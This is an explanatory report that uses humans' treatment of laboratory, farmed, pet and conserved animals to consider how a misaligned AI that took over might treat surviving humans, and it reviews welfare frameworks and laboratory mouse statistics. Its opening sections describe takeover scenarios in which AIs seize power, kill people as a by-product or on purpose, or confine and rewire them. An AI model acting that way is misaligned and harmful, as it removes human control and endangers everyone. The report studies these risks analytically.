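# How humans treat laboratory, farmed, companion and conserved animals, and what it suggests about humans kept by a misaligned AI

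## Why a future AI is compared with a keeper of animals

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have long used animals to picture how people might live if machines became more powerful than humans. Depending on the writer, people become pets, livestock, test subjects or zoo animals. The comparison is part of a wider debate about what would happen to humans if AI systems took control of the world against human wishes. The terms "misalignment" and "takeover" are central to that debate.

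An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from what its developers and users intended. This can happen because developers do not write an AI's goals directly. They train a very large mathematical model on examples and reward the outputs they like, which leaves the model with whatever inner tendencies happened to produce those outputs. A system may behave well in training for reasons its developers never wanted, and those reasons may lead it to behave differently once it has more options. In a takeover, misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world without human consent. A government using obedient AI systems to crush its opponents is a different danger, because people still hold the power.

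### Why an AI in power might kill everyone, and why it might not

The case for expecting a misaligned AI to kill everyone starts from the premise that it would be indifferent to humans. An AI with almost any large aim can use more energy, material and computing machinery, so it would keep building. Enough industry would make the Earth unliveable for humans, perhaps by boiling the oceans or stripping the living world for fuel and raw material. People would die as a by-product, much as field mice die when a builder clears a meadow. The AI might also kill people on purpose, because they could interfere by launching missiles, sabotaging factories or building a rival AI.

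In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the bleak view that a superintelligence built in a hurry is unlikely to care about people even slightly. They use "superintelligence" to mean an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks it implausible that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he guesses that a takeover would kill about 50% of living people on average and would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. The 50% figure is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is, so he isn't predicting that half of humanity would die.

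He builds the figures from three causes of death. Industrial expansion gives about a 15% chance of extinction. An active wish by the AI to kill people, or to do something as bad to them, adds about 4%. The takeover itself, in which mass killing might help the AI win or hold on to power, adds about 5%, for a total of roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the overall expected share of people killed to about half.

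Greenblatt is optimistic mostly because sparing people would take so few resources. He estimates that keeping humans alive through an AI's expansion would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A delay would matter to an AI that wanted to use distant galaxies, because the universe is expanding and some galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime. But he estimates that the loss would be well below one billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually use. He thinks that preserving the whole Earth would also probably take less than a billionth, and that keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their minds) might take about a trillionth. Even a very weak motive to spare people could therefore be enough. He gives about an 85% chance that AIs would have some such motive, and about a 20% chance that a small one would not be enough.

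It could fail in several ways. An impatient AI might count a month's delay as a serious loss. Several AIs in an industrial race might each fear falling behind. Or an AI might care a little but never act on it. Greenblatt compares this to humans, who are bad at acting on small priorities that take little effort but are unrelated to their main business.

These percentages are Greenblatt's guesses and aren't based on any experiment. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He also counts people as dead if an AI altered them without informed consent, so deeply that they became extremely different people, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. This definition matters for any comparison with animals because people routinely alter the animals they keep. If an AI reshaped a human population to suit itself, Greenblatt could count most of those people as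 dead even though they were biologically alive.

Readers on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, disputed the argument that an AI that cared slightly about humans would use a small share of its resources to keep them alive. One commenter on the forum's copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than setting aside one percent of the pantry for apples. Even a billionth of the reachable universe is at least a galaxy, the commenter argued, and an AI might always find something it would rather do with a galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant a kind of caring that sets aside a small share of whatever one owns. He argued that humans care in this way, since even people who like to weigh harms against benefits would probably not kill everyone on Earth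 to gain one more galaxy. The two sides disagree about what sort of preferences training produces, and neither can yet settle the question by observation. In a later comment, Greenblatt described himself as a bit less optimistic and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something as bad to them, to about 35%.

John Clark Levin doubts that the outcome would fall in the middle of Greenblatt's range. In a 2026 post in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, he argues that people would fight rather than stand by while the oceans boiled, and that either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He compares this with fatal airliner crashes, which kill everyone on board about half the time but rarely kill only about half of them. If an AI takes over, he expects about 89% of people to die. His worst category covers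 both extinction and a future in which a tiny fraction of humanity lives on in "zoo-like conditions".

Some people might also survive because humans are hard to wipe out. A researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, wrote in Scientific American that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but still judged engineered pandemics a plausible route to extinction. People who survived only because a disease missed them would be more like rats in a city than cattle on a farm, because no one would yet be keeping them. How long they lasted would depend on whether the AI then had a reason to leave them alive.

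### From Butler's horses to Jones's dogs

The comparison with kept animals is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, signing himself Cellarius, sent a New Zealand newspaper a letter that appeared as *Darwin Among the Machines*. He predicted that machines would come to rule the Earth, and that humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler wrote that people are generally kind to their livestock, and that machines would be kind to people because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He still rejected this future, and ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine.

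The best-known version comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who said of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), based on an interview with Minsky for *Life* magazine, reported how this might happen. A computer that could program computers might soon design a better computer, which would design a better one still. By then people might depend on such machines so heavily that switching one off would be like cutting off a country's food. A machine in charge of the economy or of nuclear defences might then rank efficiency above its duties to people, and once computers had control, humans might never get it back.

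In the same article, Minsky wrongly predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Later writers have taken his remark about pets both as a hope and as a warning. The philosopher Robert Sparrow quotes it at the start of *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) to argue that even the pets of kind owners are unfree. Minsky gave no reason why a computer would want a pet, and attributed the possibility to luck.

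Yudkowsky and Soares consider why people keep horses in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the website of their book. They note that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, after cars took over the work. The horses that remained were either still useful or belonged to people who loved them. Humans under a superintelligence would likewise need to be useful or loved, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect neither. An AI could rearrange the matter in human bodies into something more useful to it, and they see little reason to think it would be fond of people. They add that affection might not be enough, since fewer real horses would have survived if someone had sold an artificial horse that was cheaper, easier to ride and more loving.

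The comparison has since reached general audiences. In February 2026 Matt Jones, a computer scientist at Swansea University, lectured on it at Gresham College, a London institution that offers free public talks. *Will You Be AI's Pet?* (Jones, 2026) begins with his two dogs, which eat well, see a vet when they need one and do no work. In his account, some of their wolf ancestors lingered near human campfires for warmth and scraps, and over generations they exchanged freedom for security without anyone forcing them to.

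Jones then describes five lives people might lead alongside AI. In the dog's life, the AI provides everything, and the human gradually loses the ability to provide for themselves. The cat is helped too, but can refuse the help and leave. Reptiles make choices inside an enclosure somebody else designed. Birds are safe, but their cages are too small for what they can do. Fish live in a wholly artificial world and stay healthy only as long as whoever runs the tank is competent and kind.

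His lecture is weak evidence about takeover, and he does not present it as such evidence. He regards fear of a superintelligent takeover as a distraction from nearer harms, and his examples are products that companies now sell or are developing, such as software that analyses babies' cries and sensors that monitor old people at home. He contributes a way of comparing comfortable lives by the choices they leave open. However, his five animals are all household pets, and keepers want something quite different from laboratory and farm animals.

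### Keepers and their motives

In this report, a keeper is whoever controls where another being lives, what it gets, and whether it breeds or dies. The keeper motive is the reason the keeper keeps that being alive. This motive can matter more than the being's species in how it is treated. A rabbit may live in a laboratory cage, on a meat farm or in a family's sitting room, and its species is little help in predicting which.

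Humans keep animals for four main reasons, and an AI might spare people for similar ones. Like laboratory animals, people could be a source of knowledge. Like farmed animals, they could provide labour or other produce. Like pets, they could be kept out of affection. Like animals in zoos and conservation programmes, they could be kept so that the species does not disappear.

Butler's machines have the second motive and Minsky's computers presumably the third. The other two come up in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has picked up something like curiosity and something like a conservationist's wish to preserve. They expect little good to come of it, because such an AI might alter humanity to its taste before preserving it, as human nature-lovers might remove malaria-carrying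 mosquitoes from the wild if they could. They offer this only as an illustration and actually expect no humans to survive.

Specialists mostly discuss two further reasons, and neither fits neatly into any of the four groups. The first is slight care for weaker agents, which means giving some weight to what those agents want. Soares and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have argued over how likely an AI is to have it. A being with this motive need not be a keeper at all, since the weaker agents may want to run their own affairs. The second is reward from other parties. An AI might spare humans because aliens it later meets would reward it for doing so, or because of what philosophers call acausal trade, a bargain between parties who cannot communicate and who each act on a prediction of what the other will do.

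If an AI keeps humans because it is paid to, the motive that matters is the payer's. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one commenter pointed out that the bidders might include both altruists who wanted people to be free and "Weird Curious Zookeepers" who would be content with humans in storage. Greenblatt thought it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that humans found nearly as bad as death.

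An AI could keep humans alive in very different conditions. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a faint wish to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter. But he estimates that most of the resources an AI would lose by sparing humans would be lost through the initial delay, and that giving them an entire star some decades later would add almost nothing to that loss. If he is right, an AI that kept people in poor conditions would rarely do so to save resources. The conditions would depend on why it kept them, as a rabbit's do. Humans already keep animals for each of the four reasons, and some keepers have plenty of money and real goodwill. Their treatment of animals can therefore show what animals kept for each reason get, and which freedoms they lack even when their keepers could easily afford to provide them.

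## What a keeper can grant or deny

A kind keeper can give an animal good food and a warm bed, and still decide whether it goes outside, whether it has young and when it dies. One observer may call that animal well treated and another may call it unfree, and they may both be right because they are talking about different things. Welfare is how a being's life feels to it and how well its body works. Liberty is what a being may do without anyone stopping it. Freedom from domination means having no master, and a master is anyone who could interfere at will, even if they never do.

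Good welfare, liberty and freedom from a master do not always go together. A wild fox in a hard winter has much more liberty than a fox in a good zoo, but worse welfare. A farm dog that roams the fields all day may have both, but it still has a master, because its owner could chain it up tomorrow without asking anyone.

### How official bodies judge welfare

Most official thinking about farm animal welfare goes back to 1965, when a British committee under the zoologist Roger Brambell reported on intensive livestock farming. According to RSPCA Australia's *What are the Five Freedoms of animal welfare?*, the inquiry drew attention to every farmed animal's need to be able to stand up, lie down, turn around, stretch its limbs and groom its whole body. These demands were modest, because a stall only slightly larger than the animal can allow all of these movements.

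In 1979 the British government set up the Farm Animal Welfare Council (FAWC) as an independent adviser. The Council, prompted by the veterinary scientist John Webster, widened Brambell's list into what became known as the Five Freedoms. A later official wording stands in the Farm Animal Welfare Committee's *Education, Communication and Knowledge Application in Relation to Farm Animal Welfare* (2011), a report by the Council's successor. It pairs each freedom with the means of providing it:

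- freedom from hunger and thirst, through fresh water and a healthy diet
- freedom from discomfort, through shelter and a comfortable place to rest
- freedom from pain, injury and disease, through prevention or quick treatment
- freedom to express normal behaviour, through enough space, proper facilities and company of the animal's own kind
- freedom from fear and distress, through conditions and handling that avoid mental suffering

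Only the freedom to express normal behaviour concerns what an animal may do, while the other four concern bad things the keeper should protect it from. The Committee describes all five as ideals and accepts that some pain and distress are unavoidable in current livestock farming.

The other widely used scheme, the Five Domains model, began in laboratories. David Mellor, an animal welfare scientist in New Zealand, helped create it in 1994 to judge how badly an experiment would affect an animal. Assessors at the time usually looked at the procedure and neglected the rest of the animal's situation, such as its cage or isolation. Since 1997, New Zealand's rules for the ethical review of animal research have required assessments using the model.

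In the current version of the model, described in *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020), an assessor first collects evidence on nutrition, physical environment, health, and the animal's interactions with its surroundings, other animals and people. From this evidence the assessor infers what the animal is probably feeling. These feelings make up the fifth domain, mental state, and the other four matter because they affect it.

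Some feelings, such as thirst and breathlessness, drive an animal to do what it needs to survive, and they fade once the body has what it needs. Boredom, loneliness and frustration come from how the animal perceives its situation. A keeper can therefore supply every nutrient and still leave an animal frustrated. Mellor and colleagues give the example of a stabled horse whose concentrated feed meets all its dietary needs but thwarts its urge to graze for many hours a day. They emphasize agency, meaning an animal's ability to pursue goals it consciously chooses.

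Assessors grade harms from A (none) to E (very severe), and benefits from zero to three plus signs. They give a plus for an opportunity only if there is evidence that the animal uses it. Mellor and colleagues refuse to combine the grades into one score for quality of life, because nobody can determine how much one feeling weighs against another.

The Farm Animal Welfare Council wanted an overall judgement of this kind. Its *FAWC Report on Farm Animal Welfare in Great Britain* (2009) proposed measuring minimum standards against the quality of an animal's life from the animal's point of view. *A life worth living?* (2010), a review from the Universities Federation for Animal Welfare, quotes the Council's definitions of its three proposed levels.

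An animal has a life not worth living if it would be better off dead, for example because it is in chronic, intense pain. Its keeper should improve its life quickly or kill it humanely. A life worth living requires more good experience than bad over the animal's lifetime. Any harm must be necessary, proportionate and minimal. The keeper must also meet the animal's needs and some of its wants, which are things that improve its life but that it could do without. A good life is well above the legal minimum and offers chances for comfort, pleasure, interest and confidence. The Council wanted every farm animal to have at least a life worth living, and more of them to have a good life.

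In *Is 'a life worth living' a concept worth having?*, Yeates (2011) argued that the lowest level mixes two cases. In a life worth avoiding, the bad outweighs the good, so the animal would be better off having no experiences. In a life worth nothing, the good and bad cancel out exactly, or the animal feels nothing. Yeates doubted that anyone could identify an exact balance in practice.

This weakness affects the middle of the Council's scale more than its ends. We can judge that a starving animal in agony has a bad life without knowing exactly how much pleasure would offset its pain. The Council was also confident that a barren battery cage could never provide a good life. But comparing a dull, safe life with an interesting, painful one requires the kind of weighing that Mellor and colleagues think nobody can do. The idea of a good life is even less precise, and Wemelsfelder (2022) calls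 it scientifically under-developed.

### What the welfare lists leave out

A keeper could follow the wording of the Five Freedoms even if an animal never mated or raised young. "Normal behaviour" could be stretched to cover both, but the official wording describes that freedom in terms of space, facilities and company. Mellor and colleagues list sexual activity and care of young among many things that may give an animal pleasure, and uncontrolled breeding as a cause of hunger when numbers grow beyond what the land can feed. The Five Domains therefore cover reproduction through its effects on feelings. A keeper who prevented it could try to make up for the lost pleasure with toys, companions or better food.

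The omission of lifespan is deliberate. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee (FAWC) writes that its definition of welfare places no explicit moral value on extending an animal's life. It acknowledges that many people think a healthy, contented animal plainly loses out if it is killed early, while others hold that farm animals lose very little by a humane death because they cannot imagine the future nearly as well as humans can. In an opinion on dairy cows, FAWC called lifespan a crude indicator of welfare, since a herd may live long only because the farmer is slow to cull sick cows.

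For example, the Council judged that a meat chicken has had a life not worth living if it goes lame between its second and fourth week, gets steadily worse, and dies because it can't reach food and water. It reasoned that such a bird suffers for about half of its typical six-week life. A chicken can live for several years, but the Council took the six weeks as given. Under its method, a healthy bird's life is not rated lower for the years lost to slaughter at that age.

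The Conversation's *Humane and human don't mean the same thing* defends this way of thinking with a choice between 120 years of great poverty and 60 years of great wealth. It suggests that most people would take the 60 years. But that person makes their own choice and gives up years for something better, while a farmer who slaughters a healthy chicken early gives it no choice and nothing in return for the lost years.

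Yeates noticed that the idea of a life worth living may even count against early slaughter, because there is a reason not to kill an animal whose future would contain more good than bad. The main argument for ignoring lifespan fails for most people, because they do imagine the future, make plans for it and care about living to see it. A keeper that killed contented humans painlessly at thirty could score well on a farm welfare scale while taking half or more of each life.

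The lists also barely cover changes to an animal's body, apart from the pain of making them. The Five Freedoms, for example, include no separate freedom from losing body parts. ALAW's *The Farm Animal Welfare Council* (2010), a summary published by a British group of animal lawyers, reports that the Council called the castration and tail docking of lambs painful mutilations. The Council wanted farmers to avoid them where possible, and to use pain relief once practical methods existed. These objections are strong, but pain relief would meet much of them.

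The Council went beyond its own list when it considered a pig that biotechnology had made unable to feel pain and unresponsive to other pigs. Such a pig would be easy to keep free from pain and distress, and it might not mind a crowded shed. But ALAW reports that the Council opposed breeding or genetic modification that would make farm animals less sentient, meaning less able to feel. It evidently thought that a keeper should adapt the farm to suit the pig rather than alter the pig. The same objection would apply if an AI bred or rewired people until captivity no longer bothered them, and a measure based only on how people felt afterwards would not reflect it.

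None of these schemes includes the option to leave. The freedom to express normal behaviour comes with "sufficient space", but the keeper decides what is sufficient. Agency in the Five Domains is broader and covers choices about where to go and whom to be near, but an animal can make many such choices inside a fence. Preference tests show only which of the researcher's options an animal prefers. An assessor using the Five Domains would record a deer's distress at a locked gate, but would have nothing to record if the deer never tried the gate.

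### Liberty and life plans

The locked gate could matter even when the deer doesn't mind it, if deer have an interest in liberty itself. In *Do Animals Have an Interest in Liberty?* (2009), the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues that most animals have no such interest.

He begins from the idea that rights protect interests, so an animal has a right to liberty only if it has a strong enough interest in being free. That interest can be instrumental, if liberty is good for the animal because it brings things such as exercise, mates or relief from boredom, or intrinsic, if being free in itself makes the animal's life go better.

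Cochrane thinks that humans have an intrinsic interest in liberty because they are autonomous. They can form an idea of what a good life would be for them, revise it and try to live by it. A man who wants to be a monk, and later changes his mind and wants a family, needs liberty to live a life that is his own. If someone else imposed exactly the same life on him, he would lose something important even if he enjoyed it. Cochrane argues that most animals, with possible exceptions such as great apes, do not make and revise such plans, so their interest in liberty is only instrumental. It follows that keeping an animal isn't wrong in itself, though keeping it in a way that makes it suffer is, and Cochrane does not defend factory farms.

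The philosopher Valéry Giroux replied in *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* (2016) that an animal can have an interest in liberty without having a life plan. She argues that a sentient animal has desires and acts on them, and anyone who stops it from doing so is interfering with a life that matters to the animal. Autonomy in Cochrane's sense may make some liberties more valuable to humans, such as the freedom to choose a religion, but an animal doesn't need it to have an interest in going where it wants.

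Cochrane can agree with much of this. If a penned deer wants to reach the woods and suffers because it can't, he already counts the suffering as a harm. The disagreement is over an animal that is content. Suppose someone locks a dog in a room while it sleeps and unlocks the door before it wakes. If liberty is only a means to welfare, the dog has lost nothing. Anyone who says it has lost something must explain why an option matters to an animal that never noticed the option was gone.

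Some human cases support Giroux. A toddler or an adult with severe dementia may have no plan of life, but most people would still be uneasy about confining either, even in comfort, for someone else's convenience. A defender of Cochrane could reply that confinement usually makes such people unhappy, and that relatives and carers can't always tell when it does. That may explain most of the unease, but perhaps not all of it.

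The dispute matters less for humans kept by an AI. Cochrane denies that most animals have an intrinsic interest in liberty because, unlike ordinary adult humans, they can't decide what kind of life to lead. He and Giroux can therefore agree that a comfortable cage deprives a person of something valuable. On Cochrane's view, the comparison with animals understates the loss. A cow in pleasant captivity loses only the good things that freedom would have brought it, while a person in equally pleasant captivity also loses control over how to live.

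Cochrane's standard leaves a gap. A keeper could raise people so that they never learned to form plans, or alter them so that they no longer could. Their interest in liberty might then be no greater than a cow's. Cochrane can object to altering people who already have plans, because it destroys something they value. It is harder for him to object to breeding people who can't form plans, because they never had an ability to lose. The Council's objection to the unfeeling pig covers this case better.

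### Can a kind owner's pet be free?

Liberty in Cochrane's discussion is about what a keeper prevents. Sparrow is concerned with what a keeper could prevent, and he takes the idea from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit works in the republican tradition, which here has nothing to do with any political party. Its central idea is that a free person has no master. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

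1. One party dominates another to the extent that it is able to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make.
2. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can choose it at pleasure, and nothing forces that party to respect the interests of those affected as they themselves see them.
3. Power stops being arbitrary only if the people under it can effectively contest how it is used.
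4. Anyone under domination is unfree, even if the interference never comes.
5. A pet's owner can interfere at pleasure, and the pet can't effectively contest the owner's decisions.
6. So the pet of a kind owner is still unfree.

Sparrow then applies this to AI. Writers on superintelligence generally assume it could defeat human attempts to limit its power. If so, people would live only as it allowed, and would be in the pet's position however well it treated them.

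Pettit's definition fits humans better than it fits pets. A dog makes choices, but it probably has no view of its own interests that an owner could respect or ignore. It relies on other humans to contest its owner's decisions, such as a neighbour who calls an inspector. The Farm Animal Welfare Council proposed a similar role for the state, as the independent legal guardian of farm animals, so that their welfare wouldn't depend only on farmers and others with a stake in the business. Animals have such protection only because humans outside the farm have power over the farmer. After a complete AI takeover, there might be no one with power over the AI who could act for humans.

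Sparrow argues that a friendly AI's power over people would be arbitrary even if it interfered only for their good, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. In Sparrow's view, citizens can live freely under a powerful government because they can argue with it and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow sees some merit in having the AI ask people what they want and carry it out, like a civil service, but thinks this fails for the same reason, since an AI that consults people only because it chooses to could stop consulting them.

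Sparrow distinguishes an AI that will never want to harm people from one that cannot want to. He thinks people would still be unfree under the first, because it could harm them if it wanted to, though he admits that this case pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. He says human freedom would be safe only if the AI were unable to act against human interests, presumably because it was designed so that it could never want to.

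He doubts this escape is available. A machine with such fixed limits on its desires might not count as a real agent, and humans probably couldn't impose the limits on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also be dangerous, because the machine would go on serving the idea of human interests its builders gave it, even if that idea turned out to be wrong or people changed their minds.

This argument needs a sharper distinction between "never will" and "cannot" than there is. If an AI never wants to harm people because of how its builders made it, then a version that did want to would be a different machine, and that machine's ability to hurt people is weak evidence about the one they have. A better republican reply is that harm isn't the only thing at stake. An AI that could never want to harm people might still overrule them whenever it thought they were harming themselves, much as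 an owner puts a dog on a diet.

The opposing view is that only actual interference and treatment matter. This is the tradition of negative liberty, which Isaiah Berlin described in a 1958 lecture. On this view, people are free if no one prevents them from doing what they want, even if someone could. Sparrow suggests that the view is popular partly because it suits the powerful companies and donors who fund work on friendly AI, which may be true but doesn't show that the view is false.

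One of its defenders, the political philosopher Matthew Kramer, offers an example that fits the AI debate well. He imagines a giant who could easily subjugate a nearby community but has no wish to and prefers to live alone in the hills. Pettit's definition seems to make the neighbours unfree. Kramer thinks this is absurd, since the giant stops no one from doing anything and is very unlikely to start. In his view, power reduces people's liberty only so far as it makes interference likely, so the giant hardly reduces his neighbours' liberty. A harsh master greatly reduces a servant's liberty, because the servant can't both talk back and escape punishment.

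Pettit replies that if liberty depended only on how likely interference was, a servant could become freer by flattering the master until the master left them alone. That seems wrong, because the flattery is itself a sign of servitude. Sparrow predicts the same behaviour under a friendly AI. Dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them, and humans who knew they lived at a machine's discretion would have a strong incentive to please it too. He borrows Pettit's test of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. People who couldn't do this would also find it harder to make long-term plans, since they'd have to keep guessing how the AI would respond.

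Much of this can be put in terms Kramer would accept, since fear lowers welfare and people who must flatter a master to be left alone already have fewer options. The remaining dispute is about a keeper that never interferes and that nobody fears. Kramer's giant makes it hard to believe that people under such a keeper lose much merely because it could interfere. Even Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

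But people would rarely be sure that an AI was like Kramer's giant, because they couldn't easily check its motives, and those motives might change. Even someone who cared only about good treatment would therefore have reason to want a way to contest its decisions, just as a healthy person has reason to buy insurance. This claim is weaker than Sparrow's and doesn't depend on Pettit's definition of freedom.

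### Ten conditions and three grades

Food, liberty and protection from arbitrary power are too different to measure on a single scale. The ten conditions below are this reference's own checklist for comparing keepers. They include what the welfare schemes cover, along with conditions those schemes omit.

| Condition | What it means for the being kept | Treatment in the welfare schemes |
| --- | --- | --- |
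| Food and shelter | Enough to eat and drink, and protection from the weather | Covered |
| Health care and pain relief | Treatment for illness and injury | Covered |
| Freedom from fear | Handling and surroundings that don't frighten it | Covered |
| Normal behaviour | The chance to do what its kind has a strong urge to do | Covered |
| Chosen company | Companions it picks and can get away from | Company covered; choice only partly |
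| Movement | Going where it likes, including away for good | Space covered; leaving omitted |
| Reproduction | Mating, and raising its own young | Not named in the Five Freedoms; a possible source of pleasure in the Five Domains |
| An unaltered body and lineage | No surgery or selective breeding for the keeper's purposes | Pain and ill health covered; the change itself is not |
| A full lifespan | No killing before it would die naturally, unless for its own sake | Omitted |
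| Power to contest the keeper's decisions | Some effective way to object, directly or through others | Omitted |

Selective breeding means choosing which animals reproduce so that later generations have traits the keeper wants. Like surgery, it changes animals to suit the keeper, but it does so before they exist.

For each keeper motive, a condition gets one of three grades. It is needed if the motive requires the keeper to provide it, tolerated if the keeper provides it only while doing so takes few resources or while others demand it, and sacrificed if denying it serves the motive.

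Someone who keeps a canary for its song has to feed it, because a starving canary won't sing. The owner can tolerate a large cage, which takes money and space but does the song no harm. The owner may, however, deny the bird company. Canary keepers commonly say that a male sings less once he has a mate, and if they are right, an owner who wants song has a reason to keep him alone.

The canary also illustrates a test for a reliable sacrifice, a condition that keepers deny even when they have ample means and wish the animal well. A poor owner might keep the bird in a small cage to save money, and a callous one might do it without thinking, so a small cage is little evidence of the motive. A rich owner who is fond of the bird will probably buy a large cage. If most such owners still leave the bird without a mate, neither poverty nor ill will can explain it, and the likely reason is that they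 want it to sing.

This test suits the question of AI because Greenblatt estimates that sparing humans would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. If he is right, the habits of poor keepers are a bad guide to what an AI would do, and those of rich, well-disposed keepers are a better one. Even then, a tolerated condition isn't safe, because a keeper with no reason to provide it may never get round to doing so.

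A well-disposed keeper may deny a condition for the animal's own good, as when a vet confines a dog with a broken leg. Under the test, such a denial counts as a reliable sacrifice only if it is a lasting part of how people keep animals for that purpose. If it is, the keeper's belief that it is kind is also worth recording. Many keepers also have more than one motive. A canary owner who came to care more about the bird than about its song might buy it a mate, and would then no longer be sacrificing the bird's company, because the motive had changed.

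## Animals kept for knowledge: the laboratory

Scientists keep laboratory animals to learn things, most often about the human body and its medical treatment. They use mice more than any other species and have spent over a century fitting the mouse's life to the needs of research.

### The life of a laboratory mouse

Planning for a laboratory mouse starts long before its birth. Many laboratory mice belong to an inbred strain, which breeders create by mating brothers with sisters for at least twenty consecutive generations. A mouse carries two copies of most genes, and the two copies may differ. Each generation of sibling mating removes, on average, about a fifth of the remaining differences. After twenty generations, about 1.4% of the original differences should be left, and the mice of a strain are almost as alike as identical twins. If a researcher gives a drug to ten of them and a dummy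 treatment to ten others, inherited differences are unlikely to explain why one group does better.

Inbreeding makes harmful genes permanent in a strain, along with the rest. Black 6, one of the most widely used mouse strains, tends to go deaf as it ages. Researchers value some other strains for their illnesses, such as one that spontaneously develops a disease resembling type 1 diabetes. Genetic engineering has added thousands of lines with a chosen gene removed, inserted or changed.

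Staff decide when mice breed. They put a male with one or two females when a project needs young, and replace the parents once litters become small or rare. Staff take the pups from their mother when they are about three weeks old and sort them by sex into new cages. They mark each pup, usually by punching a hole in its ear and less often by clipping a toe, and may test the removed tissue to see which genes the pup carries.

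A laboratory mouse's cage is about the size of a shoebox. EU Directive 2010/63, the European law on animal experiments, requires at least 70 square centimetres of floor for a mouse weighing between 20 and 25 grams, slightly more than a playing card covers. The cage must have at least 330 square centimetres of floor, about half a sheet of A4 paper, and be at least 12 centimetres high. A cage that size may hold four such mice. The American *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* recommends about 77 square centimetres for a mouse of the same weight, and a slightly taller cage. Wild mice in fields range over dozens to hundreds of square metres.

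The researcher chooses a mouse's cage-mates, often at random so that the groups in an experiment are comparable. Some mice live alone, because males may fight or because the researcher has to measure each animal separately.

A mouse can live for two years or more, but most experiments end when it is a few months old. Researchers then usually kill it, for example with carbon dioxide or an overdose of anaesthetic, and examine its organs. Official statistics in Britain do not report these deaths separately. They grade the suffering in each procedure as a whole, including any caused by the killing.

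### Animals used, and animals bred for nothing

In 2023, laboratories in the EU and Norway used 7.97 million animals that had not been used before, according to the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026). That was 9.6% fewer than in 2018, and about 3.56 million were mice. Laboratories must report how much each animal suffered. They classed 52% of uses as mild at most, 36% as moderate and 9% as severe. In the remaining 3%, the animal never woke from the anaesthetic.

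Great Britain counts procedures rather than animals, and includes the breeding of genetically altered animals. The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) gives a total of 2.54 million procedures, the lowest under the present law, which Parliament passed in 1986. About half were experiments, and laboratories classed 1.3% of these as severe. The severity grades cover harm from the procedure itself but not from housing or transport. A mouse that spent a year alone in a bare cage and had one injection could therefore count as a mild case.

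Laboratories also breed many animals that they never use in a procedure. The European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024) reports that laboratories in the EU and Norway killed about 9.5 million such animals in 2022, more than the 8.4 million they used for the first time that year. About 5.9 million came from maintaining genetically altered lines, in which many pups inherit the wrong combination of genes. Others were too old to breed or had fallen ill. Researchers took organs or tissue from 1.6 million of the animals.

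In 2017, British laboratories bred 1.81 million genetically normal animals that were never used in a procedure, according to Holder's *Additional animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2017* (2018). They made up a third of that year's combined count of 5.53 million animals. For Germany, PETBOOK's *Number of test animals in 2024 at lowest level in years* reports over 1.1 million unused animals in 2024.

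A pup with the wrong genes may be healthy, with two good years ahead of it, but it can't be used in the research it was bred for, and keeping it takes space and money. An animal that has served its purpose is in much the same position. Most studies need it to stay free of unplanned illness, and to resemble the other animals in its group, only until the last measurement, which is often of its organs after it is killed. Research on ageing is an exception because it measures how long the animal lives.

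### Harm to the mice and to the data

A laboratory that wants good data has a reason to avoid making its animals ill by accident. Standard housing appears to do this, according to *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents*, a meta-analysis (a study combining the results of many earlier ones) by Cait, Cait and colleagues (2022). They searched more than 10,000 publications for experiments that kept some rats or mice in conventional cages and others in "enriched" ones, with extras such as running wheels, nesting material or things to gnaw and explore. They left out experiments in which only one group lived alone, since loneliness could have explained the difference. This left 214 studies with 6,495 animals.

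Cait and colleagues looked at studies of five conditions that stress is known to worsen in humans. In nearly all these studies, the researchers had caused the illness themselves, for instance by implanting a tumour, and then measured how bad it became. To compare studies that used different measures, the team divided the gap between the two groups' averages by the typical spread among individual animals. By convention, a result of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

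| Condition | How much worse in conventional cages |
| --- | --- |
| Cancer | 0.71 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.72 |
| Stroke | 0.87 |
| Signs of anxiety | 0.91 |
| Signs of depression | 1.24 |

Animals in conventional cages also had a 48% higher risk of death at any given time (plausible range 25% to 74%), and the typical animal's life was about 9% shorter. The effect was similar in animals that researchers had made ill and in those left to age.

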